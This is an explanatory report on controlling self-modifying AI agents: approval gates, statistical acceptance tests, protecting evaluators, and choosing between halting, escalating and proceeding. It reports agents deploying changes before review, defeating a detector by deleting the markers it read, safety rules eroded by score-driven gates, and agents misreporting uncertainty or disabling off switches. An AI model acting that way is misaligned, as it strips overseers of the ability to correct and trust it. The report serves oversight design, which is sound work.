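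The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. In Tallam's experiment, the new four-sentence self-description raised the agent's decisiveness score to the top of the scale and lowered its score for acknowledging uncertainty from 7.0 to 4.0, even before the agent had accumulated any memory. A cap on the number of files, like Ganesan's, makes proposals easier to review but does not limit how much they change the agent's behaviour.

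Some actions change the agent without looking like self-modification. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that installs a software package and can then do anything the package can do. A browser agent that adds an extension may gain access to login cookies. In both cases, the running agent is no longer the one the operator approved. Irregular's coding agent also changed itself indirectly, by updating a model that it shared with an application. A gate that checks only the agent's own files would miss the change to the shared model and might miss the package. The operator could instead compare the running agent with its approved configuration before each important action, and treat any difference as a proposed change, even though nobody submitted it as one.

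Finally, the rules may be in code that the agent can edit. Lin and colleagues point out that a safety check then becomes one more component for the agent to optimise. An agent that is trying to run faster might remove a check because it is slow, without any wish to escape control. *Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent that may rewrite its own code and prompts but not delete or demote the five core principles of its written constitution, which it loads every time it runs. Loading the principles only instructs the agent, however, and they are secure only if something outside its reach blocks their deletion.

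### Who may change the bounds?

Operators will sometimes need to change the bounds, perhaps because a rule blocks useful work or a new tool doesn't fit the old list. If the agent can make that change, it can get around any rule by first widening the bounds and then making the change they used to forbid. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) therefore treats who may authorise a change of scope as part of the boundary. For changes to evaluators or update procedures, it requires approval from an authority that the update cannot modify or replace. *Ouroboros* applies a weaker version of this idea by requiring a review of the plan for changes to the review bounds.

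ARYA is harder to assess. Dobrin and Chmiel say it can improve its own improvement process, including its "safety validation", and that its Constraint Breaker component removes constraints it classifies as artificial. They add that formal verification covers every change to the improvement process, and that the Constraint Breaker may not remove safety-critical constraints. The protection this gives depends largely on who decides which constraints are safety-critical. The coding agent, for example, might classify a $50 spending limit as an artificial obstacle to fixing bugs. In its defence application, ARYA runs at A3, but the end user can adjust the level. This is risky if the end user is also the person under most pressure to get results quickly.

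In the Infinity Machine, the operator makes any changes to the kernel. Ganesan wrote new search strategies by hand three times, and counts these as kernel changes rather than self-improvement, even though they shaped later results. In the system's autonomous mode, however, an agent writes the verifier for each new research task, and automated checks replace human approval. In one of three such runs, better answers would have received lower scores, and none of the checks detected the error. That verifier scored research results rather than self-modifications, but the same mistake in a gate for self-modifications would favour changes that made the agent worse.

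The company could let the coding agent suggest changes to its bounds, but always send them to someone independent of the agent. A second AI agent might not be independent. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* defines independence by who ultimately controls each party, not by whether they have different names or run as separate processes. If the coding agent can edit the reviewing agent's prompt, it is in effect approving its own proposals.

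## Which tests must a change pass before it takes effect?

An independent reviewer still needs evidence about what a change does. ARYA, the commercial platform described above, puts every proposed self-modification through five stages of checks before applying it. Suppose the company used the same stages to check its coding agent's proposed database tool, the one that reads error reports from live customer data.

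### Five stages in about a minute

The durations that Dobrin and Chmiel report for the five stages add up to between 11 and 71 seconds.

| Stage | Reported duration | What a pass would establish about the database tool | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis (reading the code without running it) | About 1 ms | The code is well formed and leaves the immutable modules alone | What the code does when it runs |
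| Formal verification | 100–500 ms | Certain stated properties hold in every case | Any property that nobody stated |
| Signed authorisation | About 10 ms | The safety kernel permits the change | Whether the tool works |
| Sandboxed execution | 1–10 s | The tool behaves acceptably in isolation, on the inputs tried | How it behaves with real customer data |
| Regression tests (rerunning the existing tests) | 10–60 s | Whatever the tests cover still works | Whatever they don't cover |

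For formal verification, ARYA uses Z3, a program that searches for a case in which a stated property fails. If Z3 proves that no such case exists, the property always holds, which test runs cannot establish. The company might state that the tool only reads from the database, but it would have to state a second property to cover where the tool sends what it reads.

Z3 also works on a mathematical model of the software, and Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge that such a proof is only as good as the match between the model and the code. They therefore also verified the actual code of one function in their authorisation service, the one that decides whether to refuse a request after earlier failures. That function has only twelve possible combinations of inputs, far fewer than a tool that handles arbitrary customer records.

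At the third stage, the safety kernel signs a token that permits the change. In the 2026 test, the kernel refused all 704 attempts on the protected core, but Dobrin and Chmiel say this does not prove completeness. The kernel signs before the sandbox run and the regression tests, so something else has to block the change if the tool fails either one.

After the fifth stage, ARYA uses a canary deployment, in which the new version handles a small part of the work first. The system watches for anomalies, extends the rollout gradually and restores the old version automatically if performance gets worse. The canary deployment provides the first evidence from real conditions, but any failure affects real customers, and a short trial can easily miss a rare failure. If the tool exposed a customer's record once in every 1,000 uses, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing no problem in the first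 100 uses.

These checks mostly test whether the tool is safe to run. An operator could try to determine separately, by proof or by measurement, whether the tool makes the coding agent better at fixing bugs.

### Acceptance by proof

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, introduced in *Gödel Machines* in 2003, sets the strictest standard. Its original software includes axioms, which formally describe the hardware, the software itself and whatever is known about the environment, and a utility function, which scores how well the machine achieves its goal. A proof searcher runs until it proves that a particular rewrite would increase utility. The proof must also show that rewriting now is better than continuing to search for alternatives, which is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal.

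In principle, the machine may rewrite any part of itself. According to *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), it may even destroy its proof searcher, as long as it has first proved that doing so is worthwhile.

Schmidhuber wrote in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* that practical implementations did not yet exist. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, explain why proofs remain hard to obtain for learning systems. It is difficult to get an adequate formal model of a complex learning system and then prove something useful about it. Randomness is not the obstacle, since a proof can be about probabilities.

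To prove that fine-tuning the coding agent's model would improve its fixes, for example, the company would need to define a good fix formally, describe accurately the bugs that users will report, and trace how the new weights would affect the quality of the fixes. Even a correct proof would be of little use if the description of future bugs was wrong. It is much easier to prove that a piece of ordinary code never writes to a database than to prove that a retrained model is better at its job.

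### Acceptance by measurement

Fan and colleagues, whose models edited their own weights, used paired tests in place of proofs. The original and edited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds, which set the random choices a model makes while writing an answer. An unusually easy set of problems therefore helps both models. For each problem i, dᵢ is the share of answers that the edited model gets right minus the share that the original gets right. With m problems, the estimated improvement is

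δ̂ = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ) / m

and its standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one sample of problems to another, is

SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − δ̂)² / (m(m − 1)) ]

Suppose the old and new versions of the coding agent each attempt the same 100 bugs once. The new version fixes 9 that the old one missed and misses 4 that the old one fixed. The estimated improvement is 5 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.6 points, so the change may well have done nothing. If the company had tried the two versions on different sets of 100 bugs and seen success rates of 60% and 65%, the estimate would have been the same, but its standard error would have been nearly 7 points.

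The formula counts problems rather than answers, because eight answers to the same problem provide less information than one answer to each of eight problems. In their main evaluation, Fan and colleagues collected eight answers to each of 490 problems and counted these as 490 observations. They also wrote down the problems, the test and the threshold for success beforehand.

A test's result can depend on who chooses the problems. In one session, the model tested an edit on ten problems it had picked because its answers to them looped, and the edit helped. On a broader set of thirty, the benefit almost disappeared, and the model decided to withdraw the edit.

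### Why repeated testing misleads

A test that rarely makes mistakes will still make some if an agent uses it often enough. Suppose an agent proposes 200 changes, all of them worthless, and each has a 1% chance of passing by luck. If the tests are independent, the chance of accepting at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

or about 87%, and on average two will get through. An automated system can easily make 200 proposals. ARYA's default search keeps a population of 30 candidates and evolves it over 200 generations.

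Many self-modifying agents use a much looser rule, which is to keep any change that raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to p-hacking, where a researcher tries many analyses and reports whichever one looks significant. In its experiments, small language models worked on school maths and science questions while another model suggested edits to their prompts. The agents applied the rule to each edit using the same 40 problems, and ZayxShawn then checked the accepted edits on 120 fresh ones. When no real improvement was available, the agents accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of these failed to raise accuracy on the fresh problems. One agent ended up 4.9 points worse than it started.

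Adding test problems and stopping as soon as the result looks good can also produce a false positive, even when only one change is being tested. In a simulation in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, checking the data 100 times during each study produced false positives in 37.6% of studies.

*PACE* avoids this second error with a test that works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1 and ignores any problem on which the two versions do equally well. The stake grows by half whenever only the new version is right and halves whenever only the old version is right. The gate accepts the change if the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row or a longer run with some losses. For a worthless change, wins and losses are equally likely, so the bets are fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. That limit holds whenever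 the gate stops, so it can safely check after every problem.

But the limit applies to each proposal separately. With 200 worthless proposals, a 5% limit allows up to ten false acceptances on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this but argues that correcting across the whole run is unnecessary in practice. In the experiments, the gate accepted almost no false improvements, while one version with such a correction sometimes missed the only real improvement. This is reasonable evidence that small prompt edits don't need the correction, but the experiments didn't cover changes to code or weights.

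### Fresh data and a fixed error budget

Reusing the same test problems adds another error, because the agent's later proposals depend on which earlier ones passed. Keeping the problems secret doesn't fix this. A coding agent that never sees the test bugs still learns something from each acceptance about which changes pass, and its changes may gradually come to fit only those bugs. Wei and colleagues point out that correcting for the number of comparisons doesn't remove the dependence on earlier results either, and recommend fresh samples or statistical methods designed for reuse.

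Wu and colleagues combine fresh data with a limit on errors over the agent's whole history. The agent can try out ideas on development data as often as it likes. Once it picks a candidate, the system freezes it, sets aside part of a fixed error budget and only then draws the data for the deciding test. A failed attempt uses up its part of the budget too. If the total budget is δ, attempt number k can have a false-acceptance rate of

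αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1))

These rates never add up to more than δ, however many attempts there are. If δ is 5%, the first attempt gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the tenth 0.045%. The chance of ever accepting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, compared with 87% in the example above. The attempts don't have to be independent, but each test must be valid given everything that happened before it.

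In a short demonstration, Wu and colleagues twice proposed replacing an image classifier with a further-trained version. The first candidate gained 11.7 points on the development images and 11.9 in the deciding test, so the gate accepted it. The second gained 0.43 points on the development images but lost 0.016 in the deciding test, so the gate rejected it. In a later check on other images, the second candidate was 0.04 points ahead, so it was probably about as good as the version it would have replaced. Both deciding tests used new random draws from the same pool of about 50,000 images, so the guarantee strictly covers only accuracy on that pool.

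The fresh data may matter more than the shared budget. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues had a program adjust the settings of a numerical calculation over 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the program accepted changes after a quick screening on eight tasks, 76.5% of runs included at least one change that didn't help. Adding a confirmation test on fresh data, with the shared budget, brought this to zero but required about nine times as much testing. An ordinary 5% test for each proposal, also on fresh data, did just as well with less testing.

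A shared budget also makes later improvements harder to accept. Wu and colleagues calculate that a change with a real but modest benefit would pass 29% of the time at the 5% level, but less than 5% of the time at the level left for a tenth attempt. In simulations where the two approaches differed, the budget mainly blocked changes with no effect rather than harmful ones, and final performance was lower with the budget. So a budget for the whole run makes most sense where accepting even one bad change would be serious.

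Fresh data can be very expensive. Wei and colleagues give a bound for the case where every round uses m new tasks. For one proposal in each of 200 rounds and a total error probability of 5%, the measured improvement must exceed

√(2 ln(200 / 0.05) / m)

To accept a measured gain of 5 points, the company would need about 6,600 new tasks per round, or 1.3 million in total. The bound is deliberately cautious, and a test that accounts for ties could need far fewer. Still, a company whose engineers merge a few hundred fixes a year would soon run out of new bugs to use as tasks.

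Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax both requirements. Their gate reuses one pool of problems but requires stronger evidence from problems it is likely to have used before. It also limits the expected share of accepted changes that are unacceptably worse, rather than the chance of accepting any bad change. Across three benchmarks and two models, an average of 45.59% of the changes that the keep-if-higher rule accepted were inferior, compared with 2.78% for the new gate. The new gate also reached higher final scores than earlier statistical gates. However, the guarantee holds only if the operator chooses a large enough correction for the bias that reuse causes.

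For the coding agent, limiting the share of bad acceptances would suit memory notes, since there are many of them and an occasional useless one does little harm. Fine-tuning is rarer and harder to assess afterwards, so the stricter limit suits it better. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adds to this kind of gate a certificate for every accepted change, which an auditor can check against the error budget.

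### Safeguards that a score doesn't measure

A change can really improve test performance and still remove protection. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studied harnesses with four overlapping safety rules, including rules against using another person's login details. As long as one effective rule remains, deleting another has almost no visible effect, so the gate that a change must pass decides mainly on task performance. In one run, the gate accepted three deletions of safety rules. The agent then misused login details in 2.5% of tests, below the researchers' 5% threshold. With a weaker model in the same harness, the rate was 57.5%.

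More test data can make this worse. If a safety rule slows the agent down, removing it improves the score, and a larger test is more likely to detect that gain. At one level of slowdown, all six harnesses kept their protection when the tests had 20 tasks and lost it when the tests had 40.

In most of their 411 runs, So and colleagues proposed the deletions themselves, so the results don't show how often an agent would propose them. They do show that a sound statistical test isn't enough if it only measures performance. The researchers found two remedies that worked: freezing the text of the safety rules, and testing each new version with one rule switched off at a time. The result with the weaker model is another reason to retest an agent whenever its model changes.

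### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

All of these guarantees assume that the agent can't alter the test. The Gödel machine can safely replace its own proof searcher because it must first prove that the replacement is useful. A statistical gate has no equivalent safeguard. If the coding agent proposed new tests, running the old tests wouldn't show whether to accept the new ones, because the old tests only measure the quality of fixes.

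Wu and colleagues protect the evaluator, access to the confirmation data, the code that decides whether a change passes, and the record of how much error budget is left. An agent that could reset this record would get a new 5% allowance each time, and a crash could have the same effect, so the system must save each deduction before it reveals any test results. Wu and colleagues also require a separate justification if the operator wants to change the evaluator, since passing the old test doesn't authorise a new one.

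The protection also has to cover whatever the evaluator reads. The Darwin Gödel Machine could defeat a detector without changing the detector's code, by removing the error markers the detector relied on.

An evaluator can be wrong even if the agent can't reach it, as the exploitable verifiers in the Infinity Machine were. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose automatic check for a successful grasp misses whatever its sensors can't detect. If the check passes a faulty grasp, the robot may learn that movement and repeat it. Collecting more data with the same check would only lead the gate to accept the mistake with higher confidence.

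## Should the agent halt, escalate or go on?

A gate can block a change, but the operator still has to decide what the agent does next. Suppose the coding agent is halfway through fixing a payments bug when it proposes the tool that reads the live customer database, which is outside its approved bounds. The company could respond in at least five ways:

- Refuse the tool and let the agent keep fixing the bug with the tools it has.
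- Halt the agent altogether.
- Hold the tool back and ask an engineer, while the agent does other work.
- Let the agent try again with a narrower proposal, such as a tool that reads error codes but no customer details.
- Let the agent install the tool and notify an engineer.

Each response determines what happens to both the change and the task. Refusing a change seldom requires stopping the task, because the old version of the agent still works. If the coding agent asks for a higher spending limit, for example, the company can refuse and let it carry on. Halting everything makes more sense when the agent's conduct points to a wider fault. An agent that has itself written a new limit into the settings file may have changed other things too, so the company should stop it and check. Refusal is also useless once a change has taken effect. In Irregular's kelp experiment, the agent deployed the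 new weights before anyone could refuse.

### Existing response schemes

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI, describes software that monitors an agent as it works and either halts it or escalates to a person when something looks wrong. How much monitoring an agent needs depends on the stakes of its actions, how reversible they are, and its affordances (what its design enables it to do). Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while lasting memory and a free choice of tools count as broad affordances. A self-modification can change these ratings, so the company should rate the coding agent as it would be after the change. The database tool, for example, would give the agent access to sensitive personal data, which the Partnership on AI lists as high stakes.

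*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) proposes more steps between carrying on and shutting down. A monitor can slow the agent's tool calls, pause the agent, cut off its access to sensitive resources or, in critical cases, trigger a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. Before a risky action, a reviewer sees the proposed action, the agent's reasons and the likely effects, then approves, modifies or denies the action. The operator also sets a maximum time to halt. In one example, the system must stop unauthorised access to patient records within 200 milliseconds, with 99.9% reliability. The paper gives a validation plan but no results, so it is useful as a list of possible responses rather than as evidence that they work.

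The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends requiring human approval at checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also describes several degrees of human involvement, in which a person approves every action, only significant ones (such as any payment), only critical ones (such as a payment above a set amount), or none, with an audit afterwards. The database tool would clearly need approval under these criteria. The note about rerunning payments tests probably wouldn't, because it looks like a minor edit that anyone can delete.

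None of these schemes covers retries in much detail. A narrower proposal is often the best outcome, since many proposals request more access than the work needs. But Amazon's cloud guidance *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* lists retrying without an automatic cutoff as a mistake, and repeated attempts can get past a human reviewer by luck. If a reviewer wrongly approves a bad proposal 10% of the time and judges each attempt independently, an agent that submits it ten times has a 65% chance of getting it approved. The company could allow one or two retries, require each to request less access than the previous attempt, and show the reviewer the earlier refusals.

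### The off-switch game

A simple model from game theory makes it easier to compare acting, halting and asking. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The human knows U, while the robot knows only how likely different values are. The robot has three choices:

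- It can act at once, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which on average comes to

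E[max(U, 0)]

Here E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. Acting at once is worth E[U], and switching off is worth 0. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. Waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good and could also be bad. The advantage over the best alternative is

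Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

which is the smaller of the benefit that switching off would give up and the harm that acting would risk.

The human's decision helps the robot because it reveals whether U is positive. The robot would gain nothing by allowing an interruption unrelated to U, such as a lightning strike.

The proof assumes that the robot and the human have exactly the same objective, that the human knows U and decides rationally, that asking carries no penalty, that the game happens only once, and that the human is the only source of further information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn more and then decide for itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the model so that U is drawn at random according to probabilities that both players know, which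 is a further idealisation.

Operators can't easily be sure that a coding agent wants exactly what they want, so the proof is weak evidence about how a real agent would behave. They can still use the same calculation to choose which response to build into the gate, whatever the agent wants.

### A worked example

Suppose a proposed change has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the company and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Refusing it, or halting, is worth 0.

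| Response | Average value |
|---|---|
| Make the change | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 |
| Refuse or halt | 0 |
| Ask a perfect reviewer | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The change will probably turn out well, but making it without asking would still be a mistake because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. Refusing avoids the loss but gives up the gain.

Now suppose the reviewer gets a share e of decisions wrong, whether the change is good or bad. Asking is then worth

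0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

This falls to zero at e = 6/14, so if the reviewer is wrong more than about 43% of the time, the company should refuse the change instead of asking.

This threshold holds only if the reviewer is equally likely to misjudge good and bad changes. A reviewer who approves everything is wrong only about the bad changes, which gives an overall error rate of 40%. That is below the threshold, yet asking this reviewer is worth −2, the same as not asking. The company therefore needs to know how often its reviewers approve bad changes, which the next section covers.

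Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The chance that the human allows the action is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. With β = 10, the reviewer would approve the good change 73% of the time and the bad one 12% of the time, and asking would be worth about 3.4. This model suits a request to raise a spending limit, where anyone can see how much money is at risk. It suits fine-tuning much less well, because the reviewer can't tell from the proposal how bad the result might be.

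### How sure the agent is

The value of asking also depends on how uncertain the outcome is. If the chance of success in the example were 99% instead of 60%, making the change would be worth 9.7, and asking a perfect reviewer first would be worth 9.9. If the reviewer were wrong more than 2% of the time, asking would be worse than making the change.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

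Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′(U) is how quickly the chance of approval rises as the action gets better, and P(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Asking is worthwhile when the robot is unsure and the human responds to the merits of the action, but it is a mistake when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human is unreliable. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

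An overconfident agent that is 99% sure would follow the same reasoning and rarely ask. Making the agent artificially unsure is a poor fix, because it then loses value by deferring unnecessarily. So the company needs realistic probabilities and should check any that the agent supplies.

Plaut's research agenda, *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, summarises evidence from 15 language models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. In models fine-tuned for chat, the probability that a model assigned to its answer did not match how often such answers were right, but answers given higher probabilities were still right more often. If this also holds for self-modifications, which are very different from multiple-choice questions, the company could use an agent's confidence to rank proposals for review, but not as the 60% in the calculation.

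### What waiting costs

The off-switch game includes no penalty for asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work showing that the game's main results depend on this. With a penalty of c, asking is worth 6 − 14e − c in the example, where e is the error rate. A penalty of 3 lowers the highest tolerable error rate from 43% to 21%.

Holding a change for human review takes up the reviewer's time, forgoes the change's benefit in the meantime, and may disrupt the task. These losses are small if the coding agent can fix other bugs while it waits. If the unfixed bug is exposing customer data, the company should take the faulty service offline rather than rush the decision about the agent, even though the delay may seem very harmful.

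When a change is easy to undo, even the small burden of a review may outweigh the benefit of asking. Suppose the bad outcome is only −1, because the company would notice the problem quickly and roll the change back. Making the change is then worth 5.6, compared with 6 for asking a perfect reviewer. If the burden of a review is greater than 0.4, the agent should go on and notify someone. But the −1 is realistic only if somebody reads the notification and the rollback works. In Tallam's experiment, the rollback only partly worked.

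Reviewers also have limited attention. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) compares the problem to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres report burnout. An agent that asks about everything probably raises both c and e for every request, including the important ones.

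Srikumar and Nguyen recommend matching the amount of monitoring to the risk. They point to Anthropic's filters for model outputs, which initially added 23% to computing costs. The overhead fell to about 1% after Anthropic began running a light check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on the small share the first check flagged. The company in the running example could similarly let the automated gate handle most memory notes and send engineers the rest.

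### When the agent knows more than the reviewer

Garber and colleagues dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their main example, an assistant has code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. The table gives the value of running it.

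| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks. The person can't see whether the code is legacy or modern, so their best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average value of 1. Suppose instead that the assistant asks only about modern code and runs legacy code without asking, since the worst outcome there is only −1. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is modern, and the average rises to 7/4.

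So an assistant that wants exactly what the person wants may still do best by sometimes acting alone, even when the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss, so better communication can restore the case for asking. If the assistant always asked and said which type of code it had, the person could approve exactly the right cases, and the average would be 2.

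Smaller improvements in information can have the opposite effect. In another version of the game, the person learns the full version number instead of only its first digit. The average value rises from 1 to 4/3, but under the best strategy the assistant asks less often. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which the assistant goes from always asking to almost never asking when it has one more possible message to send.

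The gain from 1 to 7/4 is a poor argument for letting the coding agent decide about its own changes, because it depends on the assistant sharing the person's goals. An operator who doubts that it does may sensibly accept the lower value in return for always being asked. It is better to give reviewers what the agent knows, including the code, the test results and any earlier refusals. That can work well for a new tool, but less well for fine-tuning, whose effects the agent can't predict either.

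### Irreversible harm and unfamiliar situations

If the bad outcome in the worked example were −200 instead of −20, making the change without asking would be worth −74. Asking would be worth 6 − 86e, which is better than refusing only if the reviewer is wrong less than 7% of the time. Severe harm is therefore a strong reason not to go on without approval, but it also makes an ordinary reviewer's approval less adequate. IMDA's checkpoint for irreversible actions deals only with the risk of going on without approval.

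These calculations also assume that someone can estimate the chances, which may be impossible for a new kind of change. Plaut illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which an agent must choose between two actions it knows nothing about. One gives a reward of 1 at every later step, the other gives 0 for ever, and the agent can't go back. An agent that learns only by trial and error would find out which was which too late. Plaut prefers to call such errors irreparable rather than irreversible, because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse.

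Plaut and his collaborators studied an agent that mostly follows an ordinary learning method but asks a mentor for help when a situation is too unlike those it has already met. They proved that how often the agent asks, and how much worse it does than the mentor on average, can both fall towards zero over time, even when some mistakes are irreparable.

The proof assumes that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are, which Plaut calls unrealistic, and that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones. Both assumptions are harder to satisfy when an agent modifies itself. Small edits can have large effects, so a change that resembles an earlier one may have very different results. The agent could also change the process by which it recognises unfamiliar situations, so the rule for when to ask should be in the protected core.

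A related result covers an agent with no mentor. The agent tries its usual behaviour only in situations close to familiar ones, and widens that range cautiously. Otherwise it follows a safe fallback, which may mean doing nothing. This works if a small change in the situation never makes results suddenly worse. A one-word edit to an evaluator could easily break that condition.

Plaut describes experiments with mixed results. In CoinRun, a video game, an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right kept running to the right after the researchers moved the coin. Methods designed to detect unfamiliar situations were no better at deciding when to ask for help than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, which works mainly because an agent still playing after a long time is probably stuck. Plaut notes that this succeeds only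 because pursuing the wrong goal does no harm in the game.

Language models acted more safely when they had permission to quit a task. Researchers gave 12 models 144 tasks involving tools and told them to stop if, for example, they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. A prompt that merely mentioned the option to quit raised the safety score by 0.17. The researchers didn't test a prompt that urged caution without mentioning quitting, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from quitting itself. Still, telling an agent exactly when to stop is easy and seems to help.

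### Halting by default or asking by default

The case for halting by default is that it works even if no competent reviewer is available, or if a persuasive explanation would sway the reviewer. Self-modifications are also rarely urgent, since the existing agent can usually carry on as before. Plaut concedes that an agent with the wrong goals would misreport its uncertainty to avoid asking, and a system that relies on the agent to escalate would then fail when escalation was needed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, similarly recommends that monitoring for changes in an agent's behaviour run independently of the agent.

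The case for escalation is that halting blocks good changes. In the worked example, asking a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time is worth 4.6, while halting is worth nothing. If the agent keeps halting, its operator may also be tempted to widen the approved bounds to get work done, which would be worse than reviewing changes one at a time.

Automatic halts can also stop healthy runs. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) reports that very low-overhead monitors, trained only on healthy runs, caught 71% of failures at a 5% false-alarm budget. If 20 of 1,000 runs fail and false alarms affect 5% of the healthy ones, the monitors would stop about 14 failing runs and 49 healthy ones. That may be acceptable if each stop is a brief pause that an engineer can lift, but it would be a bad basis for Khan and colleagues' kill switch.

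The two defaults conflict less for self-modifications than for other actions, because the company can halt the change without halting the agent. It could hold every out-of-bounds change, ask a reviewer about those that seem valuable enough to justify the time, and treat silence as a refusal. Requests for help from the agent would also be useful, but the gate would hold the change whether or not the agent asked.

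### Tasks that are dangerous to stop

The analysis so far has given halting a value of 0, but halting can do harm. Garber and colleagues therefore let its value depend on the situation. If the human is fully informed, the value of waiting is then the average, across situations, of the better option in each, whether that is acting or halting.

Suppose the coding agent is moving customer records to a new database when it finds that its migration tool garbles some of the dates. It proposes to rewrite the tool, with the same odds as before. Stopping now would leave the records split between two databases, at a cost of 5. Making the change is worth −2, which is now better than halting at −5. Asking a perfect reviewer is worth

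0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 4

so asking is still the best choice if an answer comes quickly. But if the delay costs more than 6, making the change without approval comes out ahead.

An operator should be suspicious of that conclusion, because it usually means that the list of options is too short. The agent might be able to finish the current batch with the old tool and correct the dates later, or move the batch back. *MI9* (2025) proposes ways to contain an agent mid-task without causing further failures. The system removes the harmful capability but keeps the agent's plan and finished work, and gives the agent clear feedback so that it doesn't get stuck in a loop. It also tracks any agents that the contained agent has delegated work to. In a medical example from Khan and colleagues, an agent that tries to open the wrong patients' records can't make new queries, but it can still summarise the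 charts it is allowed to see.

Such measures require a safe state that the agent can reach, which depends on the systems around it. A simpler precaution is to forbid self-modification during the task. The company could test the migration tool beforehand, freeze the agent's configuration during the migration, and consider proposed changes again afterwards. If a fault appeared halfway through, an engineer would repair the tool, and the agent would not have to rewrite itself under time pressure.

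### Which response fits which change

| Response | Conditions that favour it | Example from the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Go on and notify | Little possible harm, quick detection and a rollback that works | A note saying where the test logs are |
| Refuse and continue | Little benefit, or no reviewer who can judge the change | The note about rerunning payments tests |
| Retry with less | A real need, but a request that goes beyond it | A database tool limited to error codes |
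| Hold and ask | Large possible benefit and harm, a reviewer who can tell them apart, and a low cost of waiting | A higher spending limit for one month |
| Halt everything | Signs that the agent has bypassed the gate or altered its protected core, and a safe point at which to stop | A new spending limit that the agent wrote itself |

Fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into any one row, because an engineer asked to approve it beforehand has little evidence to judge by. The company could split the decision in two. It would first decide whether the agent may train a copy of the model in isolation, which is easy to undo as long as the old weights remain and the training data contains nothing confidential. After testing the copy, the company would decide whether to put it into service. Irregular recommended the same separation after its experiment, and here it also lets the reviewer see test results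 before making the riskier decision.

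## Does human approval catch bad changes?

In experiments, people have approved between a quarter and almost nine-tenths of the bad actions that agents proposed. They did worst when they saw little information or had already answered many requests.

### What a reviewer needs to see

To judge the coding agent's proposed database tool, an engineer would need:

- the exact difference between the old and new versions
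- the agent's reason for wanting the tool, including the bug that prompted it
- the test results, including failures
- the authority the tool would add
- how to undo the change, and what would remain afterwards, such as records the tool had already copied

Approval prompts often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains.

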